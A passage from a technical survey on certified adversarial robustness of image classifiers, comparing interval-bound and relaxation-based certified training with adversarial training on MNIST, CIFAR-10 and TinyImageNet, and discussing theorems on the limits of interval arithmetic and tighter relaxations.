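| 2/255 | No | 64.64 | 51.58 | 45.53 |
| 2/255 | Yes | 61.12 | 49.92 | 45.93 |
| 8/255 | No | 50.69 | 31.28 | 7.09 |
| 8/255 | Yes | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the stability loss lowers clean accuracy by 3.52 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.40. At 8/255, it nearly triples certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 10.24 points. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs more unstable neurons than one for digits. On MNIST at 0.3, a larger network was slightly more accurate under attack than the small one (93.25% against 92.05%), but the verifier certified only 59.60% of digits for the larger network, compared with 80.68% for the small one.

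### Penalising the size of the triangles

A stability loss treats a neuron as a problem because it is unstable, but some unstable neurons cause far more error than others. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, penalise the error instead. Their method, IBP-R, trains on attacks over a larger radius than the one used for testing and adds a term proportional to

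sum over all unstable neurons of u · |l|

with l and u again from interval bounds. Each product is twice the area of that neuron's triangle. The term is zero for stable neurons and small for neurons that only just cross zero, so a network can keep many unstable neurons as long as their triangles are small. The remaining cases are left to branch and bound.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* includes new runs of IBP-R with CNN7, which allow a comparison with the adversarially trained networks from the same code:

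| Data and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 (first 500) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 79.55 | 67.53 | 60.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 (first 500) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP-R | 41.10 | 29.59 | 25.95 |

IBP-R makes the network verifiable, but clean accuracy falls by 8.68 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.08 on TinyImageNet. The IBP-R penalty may not account for the whole drop, because on CIFAR-10 the IBP-R networks also trained for 160 epochs instead of 30, with a different optimiser and with attacks over about twice the test radius. At 8/255, the original IBP-R network had 27.55% certified accuracy and 52.74% clean accuracy, about 25 points below the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy of 78.16%.

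On CIFAR-10, these losses have so far been about as large as the certifiability part for certified training methods. In the same code, MTL-IBP averages 79.87% clean and 63.21% certified accuracy at 2/255. Its certifiability part is 8.36 points, slightly less than the 8.68 for IBP-R, and it certifies more images. The two methods reach nearly the same clean accuracy, although IBP-R starts from adversarial training and MTL-IBP mixes in an interval loss.

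### Pictures neither attacked nor proved

For the adversarially trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AutoAttack fails on 73.26% of test images and the verifier can certify about 1%, so robustness is undecided for about 72%.

An exact verifier can settle most cases on small networks, which gives some idea of whether the undecided pictures are robust. For a network that Salman and colleagues adversarially trained at 0.03, the error rate was 4.17% under PGD and 4.18% after the exact verifier's search. The verifier certified 94.22% of digits, so PGD overestimated true robust accuracy by at most 1.61 points.

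PGD did worse on another of their networks, which had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, at a radius of 0.1. Of the digits that survived PGD, the exact verifier proved 78% robust, found adversarial examples for at least 3% and left at most 19% undecided. About 96% of the digits it settled were robust. The undecided digits may include a larger share of failures, because a digit is harder to settle when the correct label's lead comes close to zero somewhere in the ball. But AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD alone and might have found some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed.

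If CNN7 behaves similarly, most of the 72% are robust, and the adversarially trained network could be more robust than any certifiable one so far, as well as more accurate. Nobody has verified enough pictures on a network of this size to check. If so, much of the accuracy lost to certifiability at 2/255 is given up only so that today's verifiers can finish a proof in time. In the earlier formula, C is the best clean accuracy among networks that the verifier can certify on a given share of pictures. A faster verifier could therefore raise C and reduce R − C, the unavoidable loss from requiring a proof, without any change in how networks are trained.

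## Is the loss due to what certifiable networks can represent, or to how they are trained?

A faster verifier can reduce the accuracy lost to the need for a proof. So can a network that is as accurate as an adversarially trained one but simple enough for today's verifiers. The loss is due to training if some setting of CNN7's weights gives such a network, and to what certifiable networks can represent if none does. In the earlier formula, the certifiability part is (R − C) + (c − a), where R − C is the accuracy CNN7 unavoidably loses to the need for a proof, and c and a are the shortfalls of certified and adversarial training. Theorems about bounding methods are evidence about R − C, while training experiments are mostly evidence about c.

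### Accurate networks with tight interval bounds

If there is no limit on its size, a network can be both accurate and easy to prove robust, even with interval bounds, the loosest in common use. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved this for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For every tolerance δ above 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, on every box B in that set,

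[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ interval bounds of n on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B. The interval bounds are therefore within δ of the true range. A single picture is a box of width zero, so the outputs of n are also within δ of f everywhere.

To apply this to photographs, let f give each class's lead over its strongest rival in the adversarially trained CNN7. If that network is truly robust on a picture, the correct class's lead stays above zero throughout the ball and every other class's lead stays below zero. Because the test set is finite, these leads have a smallest distance from zero, and for any δ below it, intervals can prove robustness on every picture where the CNN7 is robust. Baader and colleagues conclude that for any trained network there is another that is equally accurate and that intervals can certify as well as a complete verifier can certify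 the first. If training fails to find such a network, either the architecture was too small to represent it or the optimiser did not reach it.

The theorem works because the same function can be written as a network in many ways, and some give much tighter bounds than others. Take the function that is 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

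n₁(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

n₂(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true output range of both networks is 0 to 1. In n₁, the first ReLU ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an output range of −1 to 2. This is too wide because x appears twice in n₁, and interval arithmetic treats the two copies as if they could vary independently. In n₂, the inner ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, the value after subtraction from −1 to 1, and the outer ReLU from 0 to 1, which gives the exact output range. This error doesn't arise in n₂ because x appears only once.

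The proof extends this clipping to any continuous function f. It cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice, with its output clipped to stay within the slice. Where f lies well above or below a slice on the whole box, the bounds for that slice are exact. Only the slices near the lowest and highest values of f can have inexact bounds, at most two at each end, so the error in each overall bound is at most δ.

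### The size of such networks

Each slice network contains a list of small boxes in which f is above that slice, and this list can be enormous. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem from ReLUs to most other activation functions and found a way to test whether an input lies in a given box using fewer units. The test takes 4m + 2 ReLUs for m inputs, or 12,290 per box for a CIFAR-10 picture, which is feasible. But even a grid that only splits each colour value's range in half has 2^3,072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

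Wang and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient construction works for every function. They consider the task of finding, to within δ, the lowest and highest output of a network whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, the task is trivial, because answering "1/2" for both is always close enough. For any δ below 1/2, it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so a rough answer is about as hard to get as a precise one.

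If we had a fast method for turning any network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds, we could solve the hard problem quickly by converting the network and passing one box through it to get the range. So no such method exists unless those complexity assumptions are false, and having a robust network does not make it easy to build a provably robust one.

This result concerns the worst case over all networks. It rules out a general recipe for converting the adversarially trained CNN7, but it does not show that accurate photograph classifiers with tight bounds must be huge, or that gradient descent can't find them.

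### Limits of interval arithmetic

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) includes a task in which points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1. The network classifies each input by the sign of its output, and interval arithmetic must be enough to prove that the sign is right for all inputs within α of each point, where α is at most 1. No network with a single hidden layer can meet this requirement, however many neurons it has, if the number of points is at least 5 plus 2/α rounded up, which is nine points for α = 0.5.

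A zigzag line through the points shows why. Its slope alternates between 1 and −1, so each turn requires a ReLU with a weight of 2 or −2. In the function itself, these weights cancel and the slope never exceeds 1 in size. Interval analysis instead adds the weights' absolute values, which total about 2k after k turns. An input interval of radius α therefore gives an output interval of radius about 2kα, although the output at each point is only 1 away from zero. Reversing some of the ReLUs delays the failure but, by the theorem, can't prevent it. Networks with one hidden layer can be robust on all of the points, so the obstacle here is proving that robustness with intervals.

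A second theorem needs only three points, each with an interval around it. For any ReLU network, whatever its depth, interval arithmetic fails to prove the right label on at least one smaller interval inside one of the three. In the paper's illustration, the three intervals run from −3 to −1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3.

The result is consistent with the universal approximation theorem because the intervals in this task touch. The output has to change sign where they meet, so it is close to zero nearby, and no fixed tolerance δ is small enough to ensure the correct sign there. If there were a gap between the intervals, the output could stay well away from zero on each, and the theorem would guarantee that a suitable network exists.

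Mirman and colleagues' results only weakly explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is so far below ordinary accuracy, though the paper presents them as an explanation. The two closest training pictures with different labels are 54 brightness steps apart, so perturbation balls of radius 8 around them are still 38 steps apart. CNN7 also has more than one hidden layer, so the first theorem does not apply to it.

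### Limits of tighter relaxations

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions have at least one finite ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box. They considered the functions that ReLU networks can compute, which are made of straight or flat pieces. Besides intervals and the triangle relaxation, they studied the linear bounds used by CROWN and multi-neuron relaxations, which constrain several neurons together.

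| Inputs | Bounding method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| One | CROWN's linear bounds | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| One | Triangle | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| One | Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several | Triangle | No | No | No |

The absolute value |x| separates intervals from the triangle relaxation. A simple network for it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −1 and 3, the true range is 0 to 3. Intervals bound the two ReLUs by 3 and 1 and add them to get 4. The triangle relaxation gives

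ReLU(x) ≤ 3(x + 1)/4 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (3 − x)/4

These add up to (x + 3)/2, which reaches its maximum of 3 at x = 3. The lower limit of 0 is exact too, and the same calculation gives exact bounds for any other interval. No ReLU network for |x| gets exact bounds on every interval from interval arithmetic, but by the universal approximation theorem, there are networks whose bounds come arbitrarily close.

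With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds even for max(x, y), which can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box.

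The failure is surprising because the exact maximum is easy to find. The function never decreases when an input rises, so its maximum on a box is at the top corner. The triangle relaxation misses this maximum because it bounds the ReLU using only the difference x − y. A relaxation that tracks both inputs could use ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because both inputs are at most 1, and would give the exact maximum of 1.

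Constraining neurons jointly does not remove the problem for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), a follow-up study, proves a "universal convex barrier".

 

Multi-neuron convex relaxations give inexact bounds on some networks, no matter how many resources they have. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* also gives two ways to make the bounds exact, which are to rewrite the network as an equivalent one or to split the inputs into convex pieces and bound each separately. The barrier therefore applies to a network as it stands and does not limit which functions certifiable networks can compute.

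None of these limits on exact bounds implies a loss of accuracy. A classifier only needs bounds tight enough to show that the correct label scores highest, and the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can have them. The final proof also rarely depends on a single relaxation. Branch and bound is complete, so a verifier that uses it is limited only by time. No theorem so far shows how accurate a certifiable network of CNN7's size can be.

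### How interval bounds penalise harmless weights

Even if a good setting of the weights exists, an interval loss can steer training away from it. When values pass through a linear layer, the radius of each output interval is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. This is exact for one layer but ignores any cancellation between layers. Consider

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = h₁ + h₂

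The output y is 2x₁, so if each input can change by ε, y can change by 2ε. Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to change by 2ε each, and therefore y by 4ε. Half of this comes from x₂, which has no effect on y.

Training can reduce the interval loss by shrinking the weights on x₂, even though those weights do no harm and may be useful. Another output could use the same two neurons to compute h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂. The interval loss therefore penalizes sharing neurons between features.

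*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this effect with propagation tightness. For a linear network, it is

τ = (radius of the exact output range) / (radius of the interval bounds)

In the example, τ is 2ε/4ε = 0.5. A value of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a value near 0 means they are far too wide. To compute τ for a ReLU network, one first replaces the network with a linear one that approximates it near the picture.

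A tightness of 1 severely restricts the weights. All the routes from an input to an output must have the same sign, or they partly cancel. In a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, any two hidden neurons must therefore have input weights with either the same pattern of signs or exactly opposite patterns. If no weight is zero, only one in 2⁹⁰ combinations of signs meets this condition.

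Interval training also tends to switch ReLU neurons off, because a neuron that outputs 0 throughout the ball adds nothing to the width of the bounds. This makes the bounds tighter but leaves less of the network to tell classes apart.

### The paradox of certified training

Training with tighter bounds usually lowers certified accuracy, even though tighter bounds penalise fewer harmless weights. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The relaxations included DeepZ, which is used in COAP, the older training method mentioned earlier; hBox, which uses intervals for unstable neurons but handles stable ones exactly; and the CROWN-IBP bound, which uses intervals for every layer except the last.

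The tightness score is the certified share added up over a range of radii, with each relaxation applied to the same ordinarily trained MNIST network. A higher score means tighter bounds. The next three columns give certified accuracy after training, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Loss can jump | High sensitivity |
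|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 29.0 | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 57.0 | 20.0 | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 24.3 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 22.8 | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 57.3 | Out of memory | Yes | Yes |

Intervals give the loosest bounds, yet training with them gives the best result in each of these columns. The only exception across the study's four datasets was a fully connected network for classifying pictures of clothing, where the CROWN-IBP bound reached 41.1% and intervals 40.4%. But training that mixes the CROWN-IBP bound with intervals often beats intervals alone.

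The comparison with hBox rules out representation as the cause. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so it certifies every picture that intervals certify. The convolutional MNIST network trained with intervals would therefore score at least 86.8% if checked with hBox. Training with hBox produced a network that scores only 83.7%, so at least 3.1 points are due to training alone. By the same argument, the shortfall due to training is at least 17.0 points for the fully connected network and 9.0 for CIFAR-10.

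Jovanović and colleagues state as a theorem that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse. So something about the tighter bounds must make them harder to optimise.

### Jumps and sensitivity

In 2021, Lee and colleagues offered a theory that attributes the difficulty to a non-smooth loss. Jovanović and colleagues object that its assumptions rule out sudden jumps in the loss, while hBox, CROWN and the CROWN-IBP bound all produce them. They propose two causes, discontinuity and sensitivity.

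Discontinuity appears in a network with a single weight w:

y = 1 + ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1

For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest value of y is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one straight line, either 0 or x + w, whichever is likely to fit better. For w up to 0 it uses 0, and its lower bound on y is 1. For w above 0 it uses x + w, whose lowest value is w − 1, and its lower bound on y is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0, although the network's true range hardly changes.

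The gradient does not indicate that this drop is near. Just below 0, the slope is zero. Just above 0, the slope favours a larger w, which leads away from the drop. Intervals give the correct limit of 1 on both sides. In a large network, any neuron can cause such a jump, and the jumps accumulate from layer to layer.

Sensitivity measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient, and write each output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these can reach. For intervals and hBox it is 1, so the bounds consist of straight pieces. The slopes in CROWN and DeepZ are themselves ratios that depend on the weights, such as u/(u − l), and each layer multiplies and adds many of them. With M neurons per layer and B + 1 hidden layers, the degree can be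 as high as

2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is 60,000. This is a worst case, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The table above fits this account, since every relaxation except intervals has at least one of the two problems. But the relaxations differ in many other ways, so the pattern alone does not establish a cause. A more controlled experiment deliberately loosened the intervals. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω before each ReLU. Other versions widened the intervals by less, so they were strictly tighter than the first, but the amount of widening jumped as the intervals' limits changed.

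At ω = 2, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%, so tighter bounds helped. Certified accuracy fell to 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps, 24.9% with three hundred times as many, and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, which is no better than giving every digit the same label. Jumps can therefore ruin training even when the bounds are tighter. There was no equivalent experiment for sensitivity.

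Changing a relaxation to remove one problem often creates another. Always using the line x + w in CROWN for unstable neurons avoids switching between lines, but introduces a new jump where a neuron turns permanently off. Using the same line for permanently off neurons removes that jump, but makes the bounds much looser. Both versions did worse than the original CROWN, and none of the modified relaxations tested in the study beat intervals.

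### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sharp bends are what hold tighter bounds back, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this prediction. Instead of the loss L at the current weights θ, training minimises its average over small random changes to them:

L_smooth(θ) = average of L(θ + η), with η drawn from a normal distribution

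In the one-weight example, suppose the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1. At w = −0.1, the original lower limit is flat, but the smoothed limit has a slope of about −2.3 because some random changes move w past the drop. The gradient therefore reflects the drop before gradient descent reaches it.

The paper tries two ways to estimate the smoothed gradient. PGPE compares the loss at randomly changed weights. It needs no gradient of the loss itself, so it also works with relaxations that can't be differentiated. Randomized gradient smoothing averages ordinary gradients at randomly changed weights and scales better to larger networks. Both methods improved training with tight relaxations, as the account of Jovanović and colleagues predicts.

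Smoothing has not yet reversed the ranking of methods. A year later, Mao and colleagues still described intervals as the most effective approximation for training. Better optimisation might still bring a larger gain. Baader and colleagues found that, for convex functions of one input, exponentially more networks have exact bounds under the triangle relaxation than under CROWN's looser one. They suggest that, if the optimisation problems could be solved, there would be more good networks to find by training with tighter bounds.

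### Inside the trained networks

Methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP keep interval bounds in the loss but reduce their influence. If interval bounds constrain networks too much, the effect should be visible in the trained networks. Mao and colleagues looked for it in their CNN7 networks by measuring propagation tightness, the share of neurons that are active on a clean image, and the share that are unstable.

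At the smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, ranking the networks by propagation tightness gave the exact reverse of ranking them by certified accuracy. The networks with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness close to 0, so their interval bounds were very loose. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, tightness was much higher overall and the rankings were no longer exact opposites. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the one with the lowest tightness did not always have the highest.

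To count unstable neurons, Mao and colleagues fed 50 random pictures from each perturbation ball into the network and recorded which neurons switched between on and off. This gives a lower limit on the share of unstable neurons, and interval bounds give an upper limit. The table covers CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in order of clean accuracy.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified by intervals alone | Unstable neurons, lower limit | Unstable neurons, upper limit |
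|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 0.72 | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 1.53% | 3.42% |

The more accurate networks tend to have more unstable neurons and looser interval bounds, but at most 3.42% of the MTL-IBP network's neurons are unstable, few enough for branch and bound to handle most pictures. The share of neurons found to be unstable by sampling is only about half a percentage point higher than for IBP, though the MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is much higher.

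Adversarial training also leaves fewer unstable neurons than standard training, but it reduces the number less than IBP does. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network. Training for a larger radius did not always reduce the number further.

In standard networks, a clean image activates 42.99% of neurons on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. Interval training switches neurons off, but the better methods do not always keep more of them active. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than IBP but better clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they had more active neurons than IBP. Mao and colleagues suggest that what matters is the ability to keep neurons active when the task requires it.

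On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained networks managed this, but none of the certified methods did. Neurons that have switched off are hard to reactivate, because a ReLU that outputs 0 passes no gradient back. Some of the lost accuracy at this radius may therefore come from neurons that switched off early in training and could not recover.

### Small and large radii

At 2/255, training explains much of the loss attributed to IBP, since MTL-IBP has a far smaller certifiability part with the same architecture. The limits of interval arithmetic hardly affect MTL-IBP's final proofs, because almost none of them come from intervals alone. These limits do affect training, because even a small interval term in the training loss favours some weights over others. It is unknown how much of the remaining 9.85 points CNN7 could recover with better training.

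Easing the interval constraint helps less at 8/255. All six certified methods worked best at this radius without an extra penalty on large weights. For IBP, even the smallest penalty that Mao and colleagues tried lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%, although the same penalty had raised it at 2/255. This suggests that the interval loss already restricts the weights more than enough. Easing that restriction, however, may make the bounds too loose for a proof. Either CNN7 is too small to combine tight bounds with high accuracy at this radius, or a suitable setting exists and training can't reach it. We can't tell which by measuring finished networks, because an inactive neuron looks the same in both cases.

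At 8/255, six CNN7 networks trained by different methods all failed to be certifiably robust on the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test pictures. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 766. Mao and colleagues infer that some pictures are intrinsically harder than others. At least one network was certifiably robust on each of the other 4,794 pictures (47.94%), while the best single network reached 35.41%. CNN7 can therefore represent a provably robust answer for many pictures that any one of these networks misses, but nobody knows whether a single setting of its weights could cover all 4,794.

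## When is the certifiability part large, and when is it small?

In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, MTL-IBP loses 0.29 points of clean accuracy to the need for a proof on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and 24.43 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both results use the CNN7 architecture, so most of the difference must come from the images and the perturbations the network has to withstand. De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied both in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), which they describe as the first systematic comparison of adversarial and certified training. It tests only older certified training methods, not MTL-IBP, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. But it covers a second norm and synthetic data, which the newer benchmarks leave out.

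### The 2023 comparison

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested four certified training methods, COAP, IBP, CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Fast-IBP is the improved procedure for interval training that Mao and colleagues later used for their IBP networks. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used a ten-step attack for adversarial training, and evaluated all the networks with the most computationally demanding version of AutoAttack.

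The study reports clean and attacked errors, which are 100% minus the corresponding accuracies, so the certifiability part is the difference between two clean errors. The table shows results under the ℓ∞ norm, in percent. The clean errors for CIFAR-10 are approximate.

| Data and radius | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked | COAP, clean | COAP, attacked | Fast-IBP, clean | Fast-IBP, attacked |
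|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 22.4 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 0.8 | 32.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 17 | 37.8 | 34 | 42.7 | 36 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 19 | 50.6 | 50 | 60.9 | 45 | 58.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 24 | 69.8 | 73 | 77.5 | 54 | 67.5 |

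On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean error is 23.9% with adversarial training and about 54% with Fast-IBP, so the certifiability part is about 30 points. Fast-IBP's error under attack is 2.3 points lower. At 2/255, Fast-IBP is worse on both measures, by about 19 points on clean images and 9.8 points under attack.

COAP, which uses a tighter relaxation than intervals, does better than Fast-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but much worse at 8/255. In experiments with large radii, Jovanović and colleagues found that looser bounds train better networks. This paradox may be weaker at small radii.

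The 2023 figures are only weak evidence for this, because they measure error under attack and not how many pictures a verifier could certify. Training length on CIFAR-10 also varied widely, from 60 epochs for COAP to 150 for adversarial training, 160 for Fast-IBP, and 2,000 for IBP and CROWN-IBP. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used the settings proposed by each certified method's developers, and Kaulen and colleagues later found that such settings were often poor, especially for older methods.

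### Better robustness on MNIST

On MNIST, Fast-IBP has a lower attacked error than adversarial training at every radius. The difference is largest at 0.4, where the attacked errors are 10.4% and 32.1%. The adversarially trained network has a clean error of 0.8% at every radius but becomes far less robust as the radius grows.

Certified training can produce a network that is definitely more robust than an adversarially trained one. An early CROWN-IBP network reached a certified accuracy of 87.04% on MNIST at radius 0.4, while the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy can't exceed its attacked accuracy of 67.9%. This comparison holds even if the attack missed some adversarial examples, which could in principle have inflated the Fast-IBP network's attacked accuracy.

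Weak attacks during training may explain part of this. Mao and colleagues point out that unstable neurons break up the loss into many pieces, which makes it harder for PGD to find inputs with high loss. Certified training reduces the number of unstable neurons, which makes the search easier.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training with bounds can improve robustness even when no proof is needed. The baseline was adversarial training with single-step attacks, which needs less computation than training with PGD but can fail abruptly. When it fails, the network still withstands the single-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD falls to about 0%. Adding an interval loss, tuned for accuracy under attack, prevented this failure. With shallower networks and longer training, IBP alone gave more robustness at large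 radii on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

Certified training's advantage under attack can disappear when the adversarial baseline is better. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Fast-IBP is 3.7 points more accurate under attack than adversarial training in the 2023 study. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the best certified method at this radius, TAPS, reaches 94.66% under attack, only 0.83 points above PGD training, while EDAC, the stronger adversarial method, reaches 95.02%. It is unclear whether adversarial training can be improved similarly at 0.4, because both this benchmark and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* test MNIST only at 0.1 and 0.3.

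### The effect of the norm

The ℓ2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. At an ℓ2 radius of 9/255, an attacker can change one colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 9 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.16 steps each. The table shows clean errors in percent for networks trained to withstand ℓ2 changes. The CIFAR-10 values are again approximate.

| Data and ℓ2 radius | Adversarial | COAP | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Fast-IBP |
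|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| MNIST, 1.25 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 9/255 | 15 | 22 | 42 | 49 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | 17 | 57 | 74 | 90 | 90 |

COAP has the lowest clean error of the certified methods in every row. At 72/255, CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP have an error of 90%, the same as a network that gives every picture the same label when there are ten equally common classes. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that adversarial training did best under this norm on clean and attacked pictures, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

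Large radii don't fully explain the interval methods' poor results. Adversarially trained networks have an attacked error of 21.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 9/255 and 37.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which suggests that the ℓ2 radius is easier to withstand. Yet Fast-IBP's clean error is higher at the ℓ2 radius, at about 65% compared with 36%.

A likely reason is that intervals can only describe boxes. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the perturbation ball is a box, so intervals describe the input exactly. The ℓ2 ball is round, and the corners of the smallest box around it are √3,072, or about 55, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A verifier can use the round shape to calculate bounds for the first layer, but after that, intervals keep only a box, which includes combinations of values that no allowed change can produce.

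COAP keeps track of how the bound depends on the input. Suppose that this dependence is a weighted sum with weights v₁, v₂ and so on. The largest change to the sum is then

- ε · (|v₁| + |v₂| + …) under the ℓ∞ norm
- ε · √(v₁² + v₂² + …) under the ℓ2 norm

If all 3,072 weights are 1, the ℓ2 limit is about 55ε, while treating the ball as a box would give 3,072ε. COAP can use the smaller limit, but its relaxation of the ReLUs still introduces error.

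MNIST may also suit the ℓ∞ norm unusually well. Most of its pixels are almost black or almost white, so even a change of 0.4 usually leaves a black pixel darker than mid-grey. A network could undo most of the attack by rounding each pixel to black or white, and intervals can bound the result tightly because rounding treats each pixel separately. Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker with a radius of 1.25 can turn six black pixels mid-grey, which makes rounding much less reliable.

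The newer benchmarks don't repeat the comparison between norms. Mao and colleagues considered only ℓ∞ because, in their view, no deterministic certified training method for other norms scales to larger networks.

### Radius, direction and margin

De Bartolomeis and colleagues find that the gap between certified and adversarial training grows as the radius increases, as the allowed changes point more directly towards the boundary between classes, and as the margin between the classes shrinks. *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, an earlier version of the work, proposed the direction of the changes and the large number of relaxed constraints as causes. It also reported that certified methods did worse on fairness.

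A single neuron shows why the radius and the direction can matter. Suppose that an input has two values, that only x₁ separates the classes, and that a network contains the neuron ReLU(x₁ − 7). For a picture at x₁ = 10, there are three cases:

- If an attacker can change x₁ by 2, the ReLU's input lies between 1 and 5. The neuron is stable, so a verifier can handle it exactly.
- If the attacker can change x₁ by 5, the input lies between −2 and 8. The neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to relax it.
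- If the attacker can change only x₂, by any amount, the ReLU's input stays at 3 and there is nothing to relax.

To vary the direction on photographs, De Bartolomeis and colleagues restricted the attacker to k fixed directions, s₁ to s_k. The attacker picks one and moves the picture up to ε along it. For a weighted sum with weights v, the largest possible change is

ε · max over i of |v · sᵢ|

They adapted COAP to this kind of attack and compared it with adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. COAP had higher clean and attacked error, and the gap in both grew as the allowed changes became more aligned with the directions that distinguish the classes. A weak attack does not explain the gap, because there were so few directions that adversarial training could find the worst change exactly by searching along each one.

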